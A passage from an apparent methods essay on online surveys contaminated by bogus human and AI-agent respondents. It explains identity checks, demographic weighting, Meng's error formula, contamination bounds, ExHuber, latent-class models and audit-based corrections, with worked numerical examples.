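Recruitment can keep out many of the bogus respondents that screening tries to remove. Mercer describes probability samples as "generally immune" to them. These samples are slower and more expensive to recruit, so researchers can usually afford fewer people. They also miss people who ignore or refuse the invitation, and these people may trust institutions less than those who accept.

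Whether a probability sample is worth the extra cost depends on the question. In the earlier example with 7% contamination, a view that 2% of people held appeared to have 5.4% support. A probability sample of 1,000 would estimate that view to within about 0.9 points, which is far better than an opt-in sample of 10,000 centred on 5.4%. For the view that 45% held, contamination added only about a third of a point. If its genuine volunteers resembled the public, the opt-in sample would be the better choice for that question, because its margin of error would be about 1 point, compared with about 3 points for the probability sample.

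Identity checks make it harder to invent panel members. Prolific says it verifies identity documents before anyone can access a study. Verasight requires members to have an American mobile number from a paid carrier and personal details that match public records, according to its *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025). The company also checks members' locations when they start a survey and limits how many surveys they can take, which reduces the reward for automation.

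These measures probably help, but they don't guarantee genuine answers. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, 6% of respondents failed the AI tests even on the platform with the lowest failure rate, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Verification establishes who owns an account, but the owner can still paste a question into a chatbot.

Identity checks exclude people who lack the right documents or phone contract, and those who don't want a survey company to have their details. Mercer's result suggests the last group could be large and unusually honest, and its members could also have distinctive values. Suppose half the public objects to companies collecting personal data, and 40% of the objectors agree to identify themselves, compared with 58% of everyone else. About 49% would agree overall, as in Mercer's survey, but objectors would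 make up only 41% of the verified sample. For questions about privacy, surveillance or trust in government, that error could be worse than the error from synthetic respondents. Prolific also warns that its check for agents may wrongly flag people who use assistive technology, so screening could remove disabled people whose identity the company has already confirmed.

Vetting relies on a worker's record instead of a document. *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* reports that CloudResearch assessed about 165,000 Mechanical Turk workers and blocked about 65,000 of them. In a test with 900 participants, approved workers understood what they read better, answered more consistently and passed more attention checks than the comparison groups. But vetting also narrows the sample. It favours experienced survey-takers, because newcomers have no record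 to judge and occasional participants build one slowly.

The usefulness of a worker's approval record also depends on how the worker earned it. Every participant in Xu and Malkin's study had an approval rate above 98%, yet the researchers suspected 84% of the baseline group on Mechanical Turk of using AI. Requesters had approved work that looked good, as AI-assisted work often does. A record based on attention checks and well-written answers could even favour workers who use AI. Vetting would be more reliable if platforms based it on typing records and on whether people describe themselves consistently across surveys.

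*Safeguarding Online Research in Eating Disorders Against Fraud* recommends layered checks because no single check is sufficient, but says they are labour-intensive and a considerable burden on researchers and participants. It takes less work to verify a small random part of the sample thoroughly and use the results to estimate how much contamination remains in the rest.

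## Why demographic weighting does not remove synthetic respondents

After screening, researchers usually weight the remaining respondents to match population totals. Weighting treats self-reported demographics as true, but an operator can have a synthetic respondent report any demographics.

### How weighting works

The most common method is *raking*, which adjusts the sample to match known population totals. Pew Research Center gives the example of a population that is 48% male and 52% female. If men make up only 40% of the sample, each man gets a weight of 48 ÷ 40, or 1.2, and each woman gets 52 ÷ 60, or about 0.87. The researcher then adjusts the weights so that the education groups match their totals too. That may undo the match on sex, so the researcher repeats the adjustments until every trait matches. Raking needs only the totals for each trait, not the number of people with every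 combination of traits.

*Multilevel regression and poststratification* (MRP) does use the combinations, which researchers call cells. One cell might be female graduates aged 25 to 34 in a particular county. Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, describes the two steps. The researcher first fits a model that predicts opinion from people's traits, and uses it to estimate opinion in every cell. Many cells contain few respondents, so the model also draws on similar cells. The researcher then adds the cells up according to their size:

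estimate = Σ π_c y_c

Here π_c is the share of the population in cell c, and y_c is the predicted share of that cell who hold the view. If 60% of young adults and 40% of older adults hold a view, and young adults are 20% of the population, the estimate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44%.

Both methods assume that the people in a cell who answered have much the same opinions as those who did not. Raking assumes this more loosely, because it matches traits separately. The assumption often fails to some degree. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* tested raking and two more elaborate methods on over 30,000 opt-in interviews from 2016. The unweighted estimates missed 24 benchmarks from government surveys by 8.4 points on average, and no method brought that average below 6.

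The choice of traits mattered more than the choice of weighting method. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity to the basic demographics removed another 1.4 points of error, while the more elaborate methods never beat raking by more than 0.3 points. The remaining error could come from real volunteers who differ from other people with the same traits, from false answers, or from both.

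### How weights can multiply false answers

Weighting also assumes that respondents belong to the demographic groups they claim. Pew Research Center points out that the usual methods can tolerate errors in these claims only if the errors are small and not strongly related to the answers under study. If a synthetic respondent claims to be a 24-year-old Hispanic man, the researcher will count its answers as evidence about such men, even if the answers have nothing to do with what those men think.

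Suppose a group is 20% of the population but only 10% of a sample of 1,000, and 30% of the respondents who claim to belong to it are bogus. Each of the 100 apparent members gets a weight of 2, and everyone else gets about 0.89.

| | Respondents | Share of sample | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine members of the group | 70 | 7% | 14% |
| Bogus respondents who claim to be members | 30 | 3% | 6% |
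| Everyone else | 900 | 90% | 80% |

Weighting doubles the bogus answers' share of the total, from 3% to 6%. If these answers are 50 points more favourable to a proposal than the genuine ones, the bias grows from 1.5 to 3 points. The genuine members carry 14% of the weight when they should carry 20%, because the false claims made the group look less scarce in the sample than it was. Without the bogus respondents, the researcher would have found 70 members among 970 respondents and given each a weight of almost 2.8.

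An estimate for the group alone does not change, because 30% of its answers are bogus before and after weighting. For the whole sample,

contamination share after weighting = Σ (group's share of the population × contamination share within the group)

Weighting therefore increases contamination when the contaminated groups are underrepresented in the sample, and reduces it when they are overrepresented. If bogus respondents had inflated the group to 30% of the sample, and 30% of its members were still bogus, weighting the group down to 20% would have cut the bogus share of the whole sample from 9% to 6%.

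The increase may be modest in practice. In Kennedy and colleagues' data, 10% of the sample identified as Hispanic, and roughly 12% of those respondents were bogus. About 16% of American adults are Hispanic, so weighting the group up to that share would raise the bogus share of the weighted sample from 4% to about 4.5%. The effect could be larger when researchers weight on combinations of traits, because a cell such as young Hispanic men may have a high weight and many bogus respondents. Researchers often cap the largest weights, which limits how much any one respondent can count.

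Mercer's unscreened sample still showed clear signs of bogus answers after weighting on age, gender, education, ethnicity and region, mostly using pairs of these variables, such as ethnicity by age. Among adults who claimed to be Hispanic, 13% said "yes" to at least ten of 15 questions. The average order effect in this group was 12 points, compared with 6 points among White adults.

Quotas can make synthetic respondents harder to notice. They fix the size of each group during recruitment, so a group partly filled with synthetic respondents may need no extra weight.

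AI agents may not cluster in particular demographic groups the way bogus human respondents do. A batch of agents with personas like Westwood's would roughly match the census before any weighting, so weighting would leave the share of synthetic respondents about the same. The researcher would also have a sample that looked unusually representative.

With MRP, false answers in one demographic cell can also distort estimates for others. The model estimates each cell partly from similar cells, so bogus answers from respondents posing as young Hispanic men can alter its estimates for young White men and older Hispanic men. This pooling reduces the error in the worst-affected cells, so the overall effect depends on the model.

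### Size, selection and false answers

Weighting can still be worthwhile if it corrects more error than it adds. To see how the two compare, it helps to separate the error due to who takes part from the error due to false answers. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the first kind is the product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((N − n) ÷ n) × σ

N is the number of people in the population and n is the number in the sample.

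- ρ measures data quality. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. In a random sample it is close to zero.
- The square root measures data quantity. It shrinks as the sample covers more of the population.
- σ measures the difficulty of the problem. It is the standard deviation of people's answers, so it is zero if everybody agrees.

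Even a small correlation (ρ) between whether people respond and how they answer can make a large sample no more accurate than a small random one. Meng estimated from a survey of the 2016 American presidential election that ρ was about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

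*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. A survey run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, was 17 percentage points too high by mid-May 2021. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey, with about 75,000 responses per round, was 14 points too high. An Axios–Ipsos poll of about 1,000 people, recruited from random addresses, was about 4 points off.

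Putting the Facebook survey's figures into Meng's formula gives a correlation, ρ, of only about 0.01. A random sample of nine people would typically be about as far off as the survey was. Even a correlation this small can reflect a large difference in who responds. If half the population were vaccinated and a survey found 67%, vaccinated people would have been twice as likely to take part as unvaccinated people.

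Weighting did not correct the surveys' overestimates of vaccination. The Facebook survey did not weight on education, and people with no more than a high school education made up 21% of its weighted sample, compared with 39% of adults. The Household Pulse Survey did weight on education and ethnicity, but its estimate was still far too high. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one round of the Axios–Ipsos poll using only age and gender, which they took from the Facebook survey's weighting. The reweighted poll overestimated vaccination by 2 points, while the Facebook survey overestimated it by 11 points in the same period. Recruitment explains much more of the difference between the two polls' errors than weighting does.

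Errors of this size also occurred outside the United States. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that the Facebook-based survey in India overestimated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average, while a much smaller survey overestimated it by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys in Germany differed significantly from the official rate.

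Bradley and colleagues studied selection, not fraud. Their explanation is that vaccinated people were more likely to take part, which can happen without anyone lying. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) argued in *Big data, big problems* that differences in question wording may also have contributed. They had a reputation to defend because they helped run the Facebook survey, but they also identified a real limit of Meng's formula. As Meng had acknowledged, it applies only when researchers can trust the recorded answers.

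Reinhart and Tibshirani give an example in which half the population is vaccinated, but only vaccinated people respond and half of them misread the question. The survey reports the correct 50%, so a researcher who worked backwards from the error would conclude that the data were excellent. Errors can also cancel in contaminated samples, as they did when Mercer's unscreened sample gave an accurate figure for Kamala Harris's vote. Some contaminated answers also come from no member of the population, so ρ cannot describe how they got into the sample.

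Contamination therefore needs a term of its own:

total error = (P − population share) + ε(Q − P)

The first term is the selection error among genuine respondents, which Meng's formula describes. Weighting on accurate traits can reduce it. The second term is the contamination bias, which weighting may increase, reduce or leave unchanged. If weighting cuts the selection error by 4 points and adds 1.5 points of contamination bias in the same direction as that error, the estimate improves by 2.5 points.

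A large, biased sample can still be useful for comparisons. Reinhart and Tibshirani point out that the Facebook survey was designed to detect changes and compare places. They calculate that a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did in the summer of 2021. Bradley and colleagues reply that the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination rose. Comparisons are reliable only if the bias stays about the same across times and places, but the contamination differed between YouGov's two churchgoing surveys.

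### Weighting by the chance of being genuine

A researcher could instead give less weight to respondents who seem less likely to be genuine. Suppose that typing records, device checks and account history give each respondent i a score p_i, the estimated probability that the respondent is genuine. Let y_i be 1 if the respondent gives a certain answer and 0 otherwise, and let w_i be the demographic weight. The estimate is

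Σ w_i p_i y_i ÷ Σ w_i p_i

The researcher should apply the scores before calculating the demographic weights. In the earlier example, even perfect scores applied afterwards would leave the genuine group members with only about 15% of the weight. Removing the bogus members before weighting would give the genuine ones the correct 20%.

The scores must be well calibrated, so that 80% of the respondents who score 0.8 are genuine, but calibration alone is not enough. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 respondents are contaminated, and that 30% of genuine respondents and 70% of contaminated ones agree with a statement. The scores divide the sample into two groups, and 30% of the genuine respondents in each group agree.

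| Score | Respondents | Genuine | Contaminated | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.975 | 800 | 780 | 20 | 248 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 120 | 80 | 92 |

Weighting responses by the scores reduces measured agreement only from 34% to 33%, although every score is correct on average. The 80 contaminated respondents in the second group still have a weight of 0.6 each, so contamination falls only from 10% to 7.5%. Removing the second group entirely would reduce measured agreement to 31%, but would also discard 120 genuine respondents. Removal works better here because those 120 share the views of the other genuine respondents. *A Statistical Framework to Engage the Problem of Disengaged Survey Respondents* (Tyler, Grimmer and Westwood, 2024) shows that removing genuine respondents can bias the estimate if their views differ from those of the genuine respondents who remain. In that case, weighting might be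 better.

The weighted estimate is exactly right only if genuine and non-genuine respondents with the same score answer alike within each demographic cell, which means the scores must be calibrated separately for each answer. In the second group, only 36 of the 92 people who agree are genuine, compared with 84 of the 108 who disagree. Giving those who agree a score of 0.39 and those who disagree a score of 0.78, with a similar adjustment in the first group, would recover the true 30%. But to set those scores, a researcher would already have to know how contaminated answers differ from genuine ones.

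Scores can also introduce a new bias if they depend on opinion. If 2% of the public hold a view and a model scores them 0.5 as suspicious and everyone else 1, the estimate falls to about 1% even with no contamination. Some statistical methods reduce the weight of unusual answers without calculating these scores. Kim objects that these methods depend on a setting that is hard to choose because it doesn't correspond directly to how many answers are careless.

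### Learning from a parallel probability sample

One way to obtain scores is to give the same questionnaire to an opt-in sample and a probability sample. If the genuine people in both samples answer alike, and the probability sample is almost free of contamination, then for any pattern of answers

probability of being genuine = (1 − ε) × (pattern's share of the probability sample ÷ its share of the opt-in sample)

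With 10% contamination, a pattern found in 1% of the probability sample and 5% of the opt-in sample would get a score of 0.9 × 1 ÷ 5, or 0.18. The researcher has to know or assume the contamination rate, ε. The pattern should leave out the question being estimated, because if that question were the whole pattern, the weighted opt-in sample would reproduce the probability sample's result and add no information.

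SSRS has tried a simpler version that removes respondents instead of weighting them. It trained an isolation forest, a program that scores how unusual a combination of answers is, on its own probability panel. It then removed opt-in respondents whose answers were more unusual than those of 99% of the panel. The share of opt-in respondents who claimed to receive workers' compensation, Social Security and food stamps at the same time fell from about 7% to 3%. The true share is close to zero. The share with an abnormally high number of "yes" answers fell from about 6% to under 2%.

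A model trained on the opt-in sample alone worked much less well. SSRS explains that such a sample can contain so many bogus respondents that their answers no longer look unusual. This explanation is plausible, although SSRS has a commercial interest in showing that a probability sample is necessary, because it sells both the panel and a service for blending it with opt-in samples. SSRS also reports that the method did not fully bring the opt-in results into line with the panel's. Pew Research Center has cautioned that blending the two kinds of sample may reduce error for some groups and increase it for others.

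The method works better against bogus human respondents who say "yes" to everything than against AI respondents. AI agents with personas tend to give typical answers, so a program that looks for unusual answers may rate the agents as more normal than many real people. It could remove genuine people with rare combinations of values and keep the agents. SSRS tries to limit such losses by judging all of a respondent's answers together and flagging only extreme cases, but its results do not show how many of the people it removed were genuine.

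Unless researchers know which respondents are synthetic, they cannot tell whether a model's scores are well calibrated. They can check the scores only against respondents whose status they have established in some other way. Li (2022) described the same problem in research on inattentive respondents, where researchers could not evaluate competing statistical corrections because they lacked ground truth.

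## Estimating human opinion when the contamination is not fully known

Suppose 30% of the respondents in a survey agree with a statement, and some respondents are not genuine. The researcher wants to know what share of the real people agree. How precisely the researcher can estimate that share depends on what they know about the contamination.

### Subtracting known contamination

If the researcher knows both the contamination share, ε, and the share of contaminated answers that agree, Q, they can run the bias formula backwards:

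P = (observed share − εQ) ÷ (1 − ε)

With ε at 10% and Q at 80%, contaminated answers account for 8 of the 30 points. The other 22 points come from the 90% of respondents who are genuine, so P is 22 ÷ 90, or 24.4%.

Researchers rarely know Q exactly. They can estimate it from the respondents that a screening check caught, but those who got past the check may answer differently. The resulting error in P is the error in Q multiplied by ε ÷ (1 − ε), which is one ninth here. If Q is really 60%, then P is 26.7%, so a 20-point error in Q changes P by only 2.2 points. In a subgroup with 30% contamination, the same error would change P by almost 9 points.

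A wrong value for ε can distort the estimate more. With Q still at 80%, P would be 27.4% if ε were 5%, and 21.2% if ε were 15%. Errors matter most when a view is rare. In the earlier stealing example, the correct Q of 50% recovers the true 2% from the observed 5.4%. A guess of 40% would give 2.8%, and a guess of 60% would give 1.3%.

If the estimate of human agreement is negative, the assumed share of contaminated answers (ε) or their rate of agreement (Q) is too high, because contaminated answers can't account for more agreement than the survey recorded. For example, if 30% of all answers agree and Q is 80%, ε can't exceed 37.5%.

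Some question designs fix Q in advance. In the crosswise model, a way of asking about sensitive subjects, respondents see a sensitive statement beside a harmless one whose frequency the researcher knows, such as having a birthday in a certain month. They report only whether exactly one of the statements is true. If people click at random, their answers look as if half of them had the sensitive trait, so Q is 50%. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (2020) finds that the bias grows as inattentive respondents become more common and the trait becomes rarer, as ε(Q − P) implies, and offers a correction. But an AI agent that follows the instructions would not click at random, so the design would not fix its Q.

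### Bounds from a ceiling on ε

A researcher who knows nothing about Q, but is confident that contamination is no higher than some ceiling, such as 10%, can still find bounds on the human share, meaning the lowest and highest values that fit the data. Horowitz and Manski derived such bounds for two kinds of error in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992). A later version appeared in *Econometrica* as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995).

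Take 100 records, of which 30 agree and 10 have no person behind them. If all ten of the false records agree, then 20 of the 90 real people do, or 22.2%. If none of the ten agrees, then 30 of the 90 people do, or 33.3%. Writing p for the observed share, the bounds for added records are

(p − ε) ÷ (1 − ε) ≤ human share ≤ p ÷ (1 − ε)

This range comes from setting Q to 100% and then to zero in the subtraction formula. A smaller ε gives a narrower range inside this one, so knowing an upper limit on ε is enough.

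Now suppose that the ten false answers come from real members of the population who let a chatbot choose for them. All 100 people belong in the estimate, but the true opinions of ten are hidden. If those ten submitted "agree" and really disagree, the human share is 20%. If they submitted "disagree" and really agree, it is 40%. The bounds for replaced answers are therefore

p − ε ≤ human share ≤ p + ε

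These wider bounds apply to AI-assisted people, because each of them has an opinion that the data don't contain. That opinion may also be related to their use of AI. For example, people who are undecided or embarrassed by their views might be more likely to ask a chatbot. The narrower bounds apply to autonomous agents on invented accounts, since no real person's opinion is missing. A genuine panel member who delegates the survey to an agent counts as AI-assisted.

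Horowitz and Manski also apply the narrower bounds to replaced answers when the errors are unrelated to people's true opinions. They call this case "contaminated sampling" and the unrestricted case "corrupted sampling", although "contamination" in the broader sense covers both.

Many samples contain both records with no person behind them and records of real people whose answers were replaced with synthetic ones. Suppose a share p of all records give a particular answer, a share a have no person behind them, and a share r have replaced answers. The share of the real people who would give that answer themselves then lies between (p − a − r) ÷ (1 − a) and (p + r) ÷ (1 − a). If p is 30%, a is 3% and r is 7%, the range is 20.6% to 38.1%.

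### How useful the bounds are

The bounds are tight when a view is common and contamination is low. If at most 1% of responses on a vetted panel are AI-generated, which is plausible, then 30% observed support for a view implies human support between 29.3% and 30.3% with added records, or between 29% and 31% with replaced answers. For a view with 2% observed support, the ranges are 1% to 2% and 1% to 3%. Once the ceiling on contamination reaches the observed share, the lower bound is zero, and the survey no longer shows that any real person holds the view. Horowitz and Manski call this level of contamination the identification breakdown point.

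In *Skip sequencing*, Manski and Molinari (2008) applied the bounds to a survey in which 7.3% of older respondents said they needed help with bathing or showering. Reliability studies of similar questions suggested that the error rate was at most 17% in one case and 36% in another. If the error rate were at most 25%, the true share could be anything from zero to 32.3%. If errors were also unrelated to whether people needed help, the upper bound would fall to 9.7%. Because that assumption removes more than two thirds of the range, a researcher who makes it should state it explicitly.

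A screening check can put a ceiling on ε if a trial has established the check's minimum accuracy. Suppose a check flags 9% of a sample, catches at least 60% of contaminated responses and clears at least 95% of genuine ones. ε is highest, at 15% (0.09 ÷ 0.60), if every flag is correct but the check catches only 60% of the contamination. It is lowest, at 4.2%, if the check catches all the contamination but also flags 5% of genuine responses. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) derives this range for language models that label text, but the same algebra works for any check that sorts cases into two kinds.

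The ceiling on the share of bogus respondents must be higher for a subgroup if every bogus respondent might claim to belong to it. If the ceiling is 7% for a whole sample, it is 35% for adults under 30, who make up about a fifth of the sample. In the opt-in poll on the Holocaust, 20% of young adults agreed that it was a myth. With a 35% ceiling, the share among genuine young respondents could be anywhere from zero to 31%, so the poll could not establish that any of them held the view.

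Researchers can also calculate bounds for a whole distribution, but the shares must add up to 100%, so they can't all be at their upper bounds. Medians are fairly robust. If 10% of the records were added, the median of the genuine answers lies between the 45th and 55th percentiles of the observed answers. If 10% of the answers were replaced, it lies between the 40th and 60th. On a short scale, those percentiles often fall on the same answer.

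The true value may lie anywhere in the range, so the middle is not a best guess. In the earlier five-point example with 20% AI answers, 48% of the sample held strong opinions, and the bounds for added records are 35% and 60%. The true share was 60%, the top of the range, because the AI answers never used the ends of the scale. Horowitz and Manski argue that when data can only bound a quantity, there is little reason to report a single estimate. People who commission surveys usually want one number, but they would need a reason beyond the data to choose it.

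The bounds do not account for sampling error. Marbach, who uses similar bounds for incomplete census tables, recalculates them for many plausible versions of the survey estimates and reports the shortest interval that contains 95% of the resulting ranges. A rougher method extends each end by its own margin of error. The range of 22.2% to 33.3% then grows to about 19% to 36% with 1,000 respondents, or about 21% to 34% with 10,000. No sample size can make it narrower than the original bounds.

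### Using the shape of the contaminated answers

A researcher who wants a narrower range has to assume something about how contaminated answers differ from genuine ones. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that the contamination share can't be estimated without such an assumption. If the two groups might answer identically, every share from zero to 100% fits the data equally well.

Kim proposes a method called ExHuber, which adds structure to Huber's contamination model. Kim applies it to scale scores, the totals that people get from several related questions. The researcher first chooses a family of curves that could describe genuine scores, and then sets two priors, which state what is plausible before seeing the data:

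- The prior on ε expresses how much contamination to expect. A researcher can set its average to 10%, for example, if similar surveys had about that much.
- The prior on Q expresses how many different scores the contaminated answers are likely to fall on. It can treat all patterns alike or favour a few scores, without specifying which.

ExHuber averages over every way of dividing the respondents at each score into genuine and contaminated. The result measures how well each curve fits the data, so the researcher does not have to decide whom to remove.

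Suppose 500 people answer ten five-point questions, giving totals from 0 to 40, and 50 of them choose the middle option every time. Those 50 all score 20, which creates a spike in the distribution. A smooth curve that fits the neighbouring scores cannot also fit the spike, so ExHuber counts most of the excess as contamination.

The estimate converges on the truth because the contamination leaves most scores untouched. At those scores, the observed frequency is the genuine frequency multiplied by 1 − ε, so the ratios between the observed frequencies are correct. If there are enough untouched scores, only one curve in the family fits them all, and a larger sample makes that curve easier to identify. Kim's proof requires a minimum number of untouched scores. Even with no contamination and a one-parameter curve, the minimum is six possible scores, so the guarantee doesn't cover a single five-point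 question.

The method also depends on genuine opinions following the assumed curve. In the World Values Survey data on euthanasia, answers clustered at "never", at "always" and around the middle. A curve with one hump can't reproduce that pattern, and ExHuber might treat people who sincerely answered "never" or "always" as contamination. Kim acknowledges that the estimate of ε includes any failure of the curve to fit, so it doesn't measure careless answering alone.

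When contaminated answers can take any form, Kim proves a much weaker guarantee. With a prior that treats all patterns alike, the method favours the curve that needs the least contamination to explain the data. That curve can differ from the truth by up to 2ε on any share, or 20 percentage points with 10% contamination. This is because the observed distribution is at most ε away from both the true and the fitted distributions, and in the worst case the two errors add up. The uncorrected shares are never wrong by more than ε, so this guarantee alone is no reason to use the method. The method's advantage comes from assuming that contamination falls on few values.

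### Tests of ExHuber

Kim's simulations show how much the estimates depend on that assumption. In the main set, 500 simulated respondents answered ten questions, and 0% to 40% of them were careless. When careless respondents repeated one option or a sequence such as 1-2-3-4-5, ExHuber stayed accurate at every level of contamination. When they answered at random or each favoured certain options, their totals overlapped with those of genuine respondents, and every method made errors.

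A second set of simulations used 20 yes-or-no questions, to which genuine respondents said "yes" 30% of the time on average. When careless respondents said "yes" 75% of the time, ExHuber's 95% intervals contained the true value in 94% to 97% of runs, with contamination of up to 30%. When careless respondents said "yes" 45% of the time, the intervals contained the true value in 59% of runs at 10% contamination and in 10% of runs at 20%. No prior on ε solved this problem. The bias was modest, about 1.5 points at 10% contamination, but the intervals understated the uncertainty.

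Kim also analysed real answers from 394 crowdsourced participants to a questionnaire about five personality traits. About a third had failed at least one of two attention checks. Those who passed both served as a reference group, although passing doesn't prove that someone answered carefully. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Trait | Passed both checks | No correction | ExHuber | Latent-class model |
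|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.477 | 0.496 | 0.498 | 0.482 |
| Agreeableness | 0.688 | 0.652 | 0.645 | 0.677 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.710 | 0.668 | 0.701 | 0.702 |
| Neuroticism | 0.457 | 0.468 | 0.475 | 0.457 |
| Openness | 0.629 | 0.607 | 0.614 | 0.616 |

ExHuber removed most of the error for conscientiousness and some of it for openness, but did slightly worse than no correction on the other three traits. Kim explains that the scores of people who failed the checks overlapped with everyone else's across most of each scale. The estimated contamination share ranged from 8% for one trait to 28% for another, although the same people answered all the questions.

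Whether AI answers meet ExHuber's condition depends on how operators produce them. Many accounts running one model without a persona would give nearly identical answers, so their totals would fall on a few scores. Bogus humans who agree with everything would also share a single total. But agents with different personas would have totals spread across much of the human range, as in the simulations where ExHuber failed. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, each simulated respondent imitated one real person from a written portrait. Perfect imitations would not bias the overall distribution. The harmful case for ExHuber is agents whose scores vary as much as people's but lean in a different direction.

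### Patterns across many questions

A total score can hide contradictions between answers. Someone who strongly agrees both that children should obey their parents and that children should question them gets a moderate score, but the combination suggests that they weren't reading the questions. Latent-class models, such as the one in the last column of the table, use combinations of answers to divide respondents into groups that nobody observes directly.

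*Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding* (Uglanova, Nagy and Ulitzsch, 2026) describes the usual mixture model, which has two classes of respondents. In the attentive class, answers depend on a person's opinions and on what each question asks. In the careless class, answers don't depend on the question's content, although people may favour certain options. The model estimates the opinions of the attentive class and each respondent's probability of belonging to it.

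Suppose 10% of respondents click at random and contradict themselves on half of all pairs of opposite statements, while attentive respondents do so on 5%. If a respondent contradicts themselves on one pair, the probability that they are clicking at random is (0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 53%. If they contradict themselves on three pairs out of three, it is 99%.

Longer questionnaires therefore help, as do questions worded in opposite directions. Uglanova and colleagues add that it helps to mix statements that most people accept with statements that most people reject, because careless respondents answer both kinds the same way. *Automated Bot Detection Using Bayesian Latent Class Models in Online Surveys* (Roman, Brandt and Miller, 2022) cites simulations in which a similar model classified 83% of respondents correctly with ten questions and 95% with twenty.

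Roman and colleagues tested their model on simulated bots that answered at random, matching the model's assumption, and it detected at least 96% of them in every condition. They then applied it to a real survey of 395 Mechanical Turk workers about authoritarianism, nationalism and support for social hierarchy. Duplicate internet addresses or locations had identified 159 respondents as bots, a term they also use for people in click farms. The model flagged 71% of these and 5% of the others. Removing everyone it flagged would have reduced the known contamination from 40% to about 17%, which is still too high for most purposes.

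The correction raised the correlation between authoritarianism and support for hierarchy from 0.77 to 0.89. Random answers weaken correlations, so part of this increase is probably real. But the model identifies bots partly by their inconsistent answers, so it may also have excluded sincere people with unusual combinations of views. Uglanova and colleagues warn that even a clearly separate class of respondents may reflect something other than carelessness.

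Other models of this kind estimate the contamination share. *Supervised Classes, Unsupervised Mixing Proportions* (Ilagan and Falk, 2022) estimates it from measures of how unusual each respondent's answers are. In simulations, the cutoffs derived from this estimate stayed accurate across a range of contamination shares if the researcher had correctly described how bots answer.

That description could be badly wrong for AI agents. An agent that reads every question and remembers its earlier answers will seldom contradict itself, so a two-class model will probably put it in the attentive class. Wu and Xiao found that language models can also overstate how consistent people's views are. The two-class model might then rate agents as more attentive than people who are torn. Latent-class models suit surveys contaminated by careless humans or crude bots, but I know of no comparable evidence that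 they work against capable agents.

### Correcting with a verified subsample

Instead of making assumptions about Q, a researcher can choose a small random part of the sample and find out who in it is genuine. The difference that verification makes in this audit then serves as a correction for the whole sample:

corrected share = share in full sample − (share in audit before verification − share in audit after verification)

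Suppose that 30% of a full sample of 10,000 agree with a statement. In a random audit of 500 of these respondents, 31% agree overall, but only 25% of those verified as genuine agree. Contamination raised agreement in the audit by six percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the full sample is 30 − 6, or 24%.

This is a simple case of prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for researchers who have many predictions from a machine-learning system and a few trustworthy measurements. In a contaminated survey, the submitted answers take the place of the predictions. For averages and shares, this is the same as the difference estimator, which survey statisticians already used. The method needs no assumption about why the submitted answers are wrong.

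The researcher could simply report the 25% from the audit, but 500 people are a small sample. Suppose that 448 of them are genuine and 112 of those agree. The margin of error for the 25% is then about 4 points. The margin for the corrected figure has two parts, one for the estimated correction and one for the full sample:

1.96 × √(0.048 ÷ 500 + 0.21 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 2.1 points

Here 0.048 is the variance of the audited respondents' contributions to the correction, and 0.21 is the variance of the answers in the full sample. Using the full sample nearly halves the margin, from 4 points to 2.1. Most of the remaining margin comes from the audit, so a larger full sample would barely reduce it, while an audit of 2,000 would reduce it to about 1.3 points.

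For rare views, the correction can be less precise than the audit alone. In the stealing example, 500 audited respondents would include about nine genuine supporters and 17 or 18 false ones. The margin of error would be about 1.3 points using only the verified respondents, but 1.6 points with the full correction, because the submitted answers are poor evidence of the true ones. Angelopoulos's *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by using the data to decide how much weight to give the large sample. In this example, the best weight is a little over a third, which reduces the margin to about 1 point. This method is essentially never worse than either alternative.

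An audit sample drawn from an opt-in panel corrects for false answers but not for who joined the panel. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to AI predictions, using a probability sample both to define the population and to measure the prediction errors.

### What verification has to establish

The right method of verification depends on the view the researcher wants to measure. A video call can screen out invented respondents by establishing that an account belongs to a member of the population, but it can't show what an AI-assisted person would have answered unaided. To find that out, the researcher has to ask the question again with no software available and compare each person's two answers. This comparison can introduce errors, because some people will change their minds between interviews and some will give a more respectable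 answer to an interviewer.

The audited respondents must also be a random subset of the sample, and people's willingness to take part must be unrelated to their opinions. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) point out that prediction-powered inference assumes a random set of true answers, but in practice people often choose whether to provide them. For example, more than half of Mercer's respondents declined to identify themselves.

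Suppose that 400 of the 500 people in the audit are verified as genuine, and 100 of those agreed with the statement. The other 100 people refuse or never reply, and 55 of them had agreed. The estimates are the same as before, 31% before verification and 25% afterwards. But if all 100 nonrespondents are also genuine, the true share in the audit is 31%, and the six-point correction is entirely wrong. If only some of them are genuine, the share could be anywhere from 22% to 34%. That range is about as wide as the bounds for 10% added records, so a nonresponse rate of one in five would cancel nearly all the benefit of the audit.

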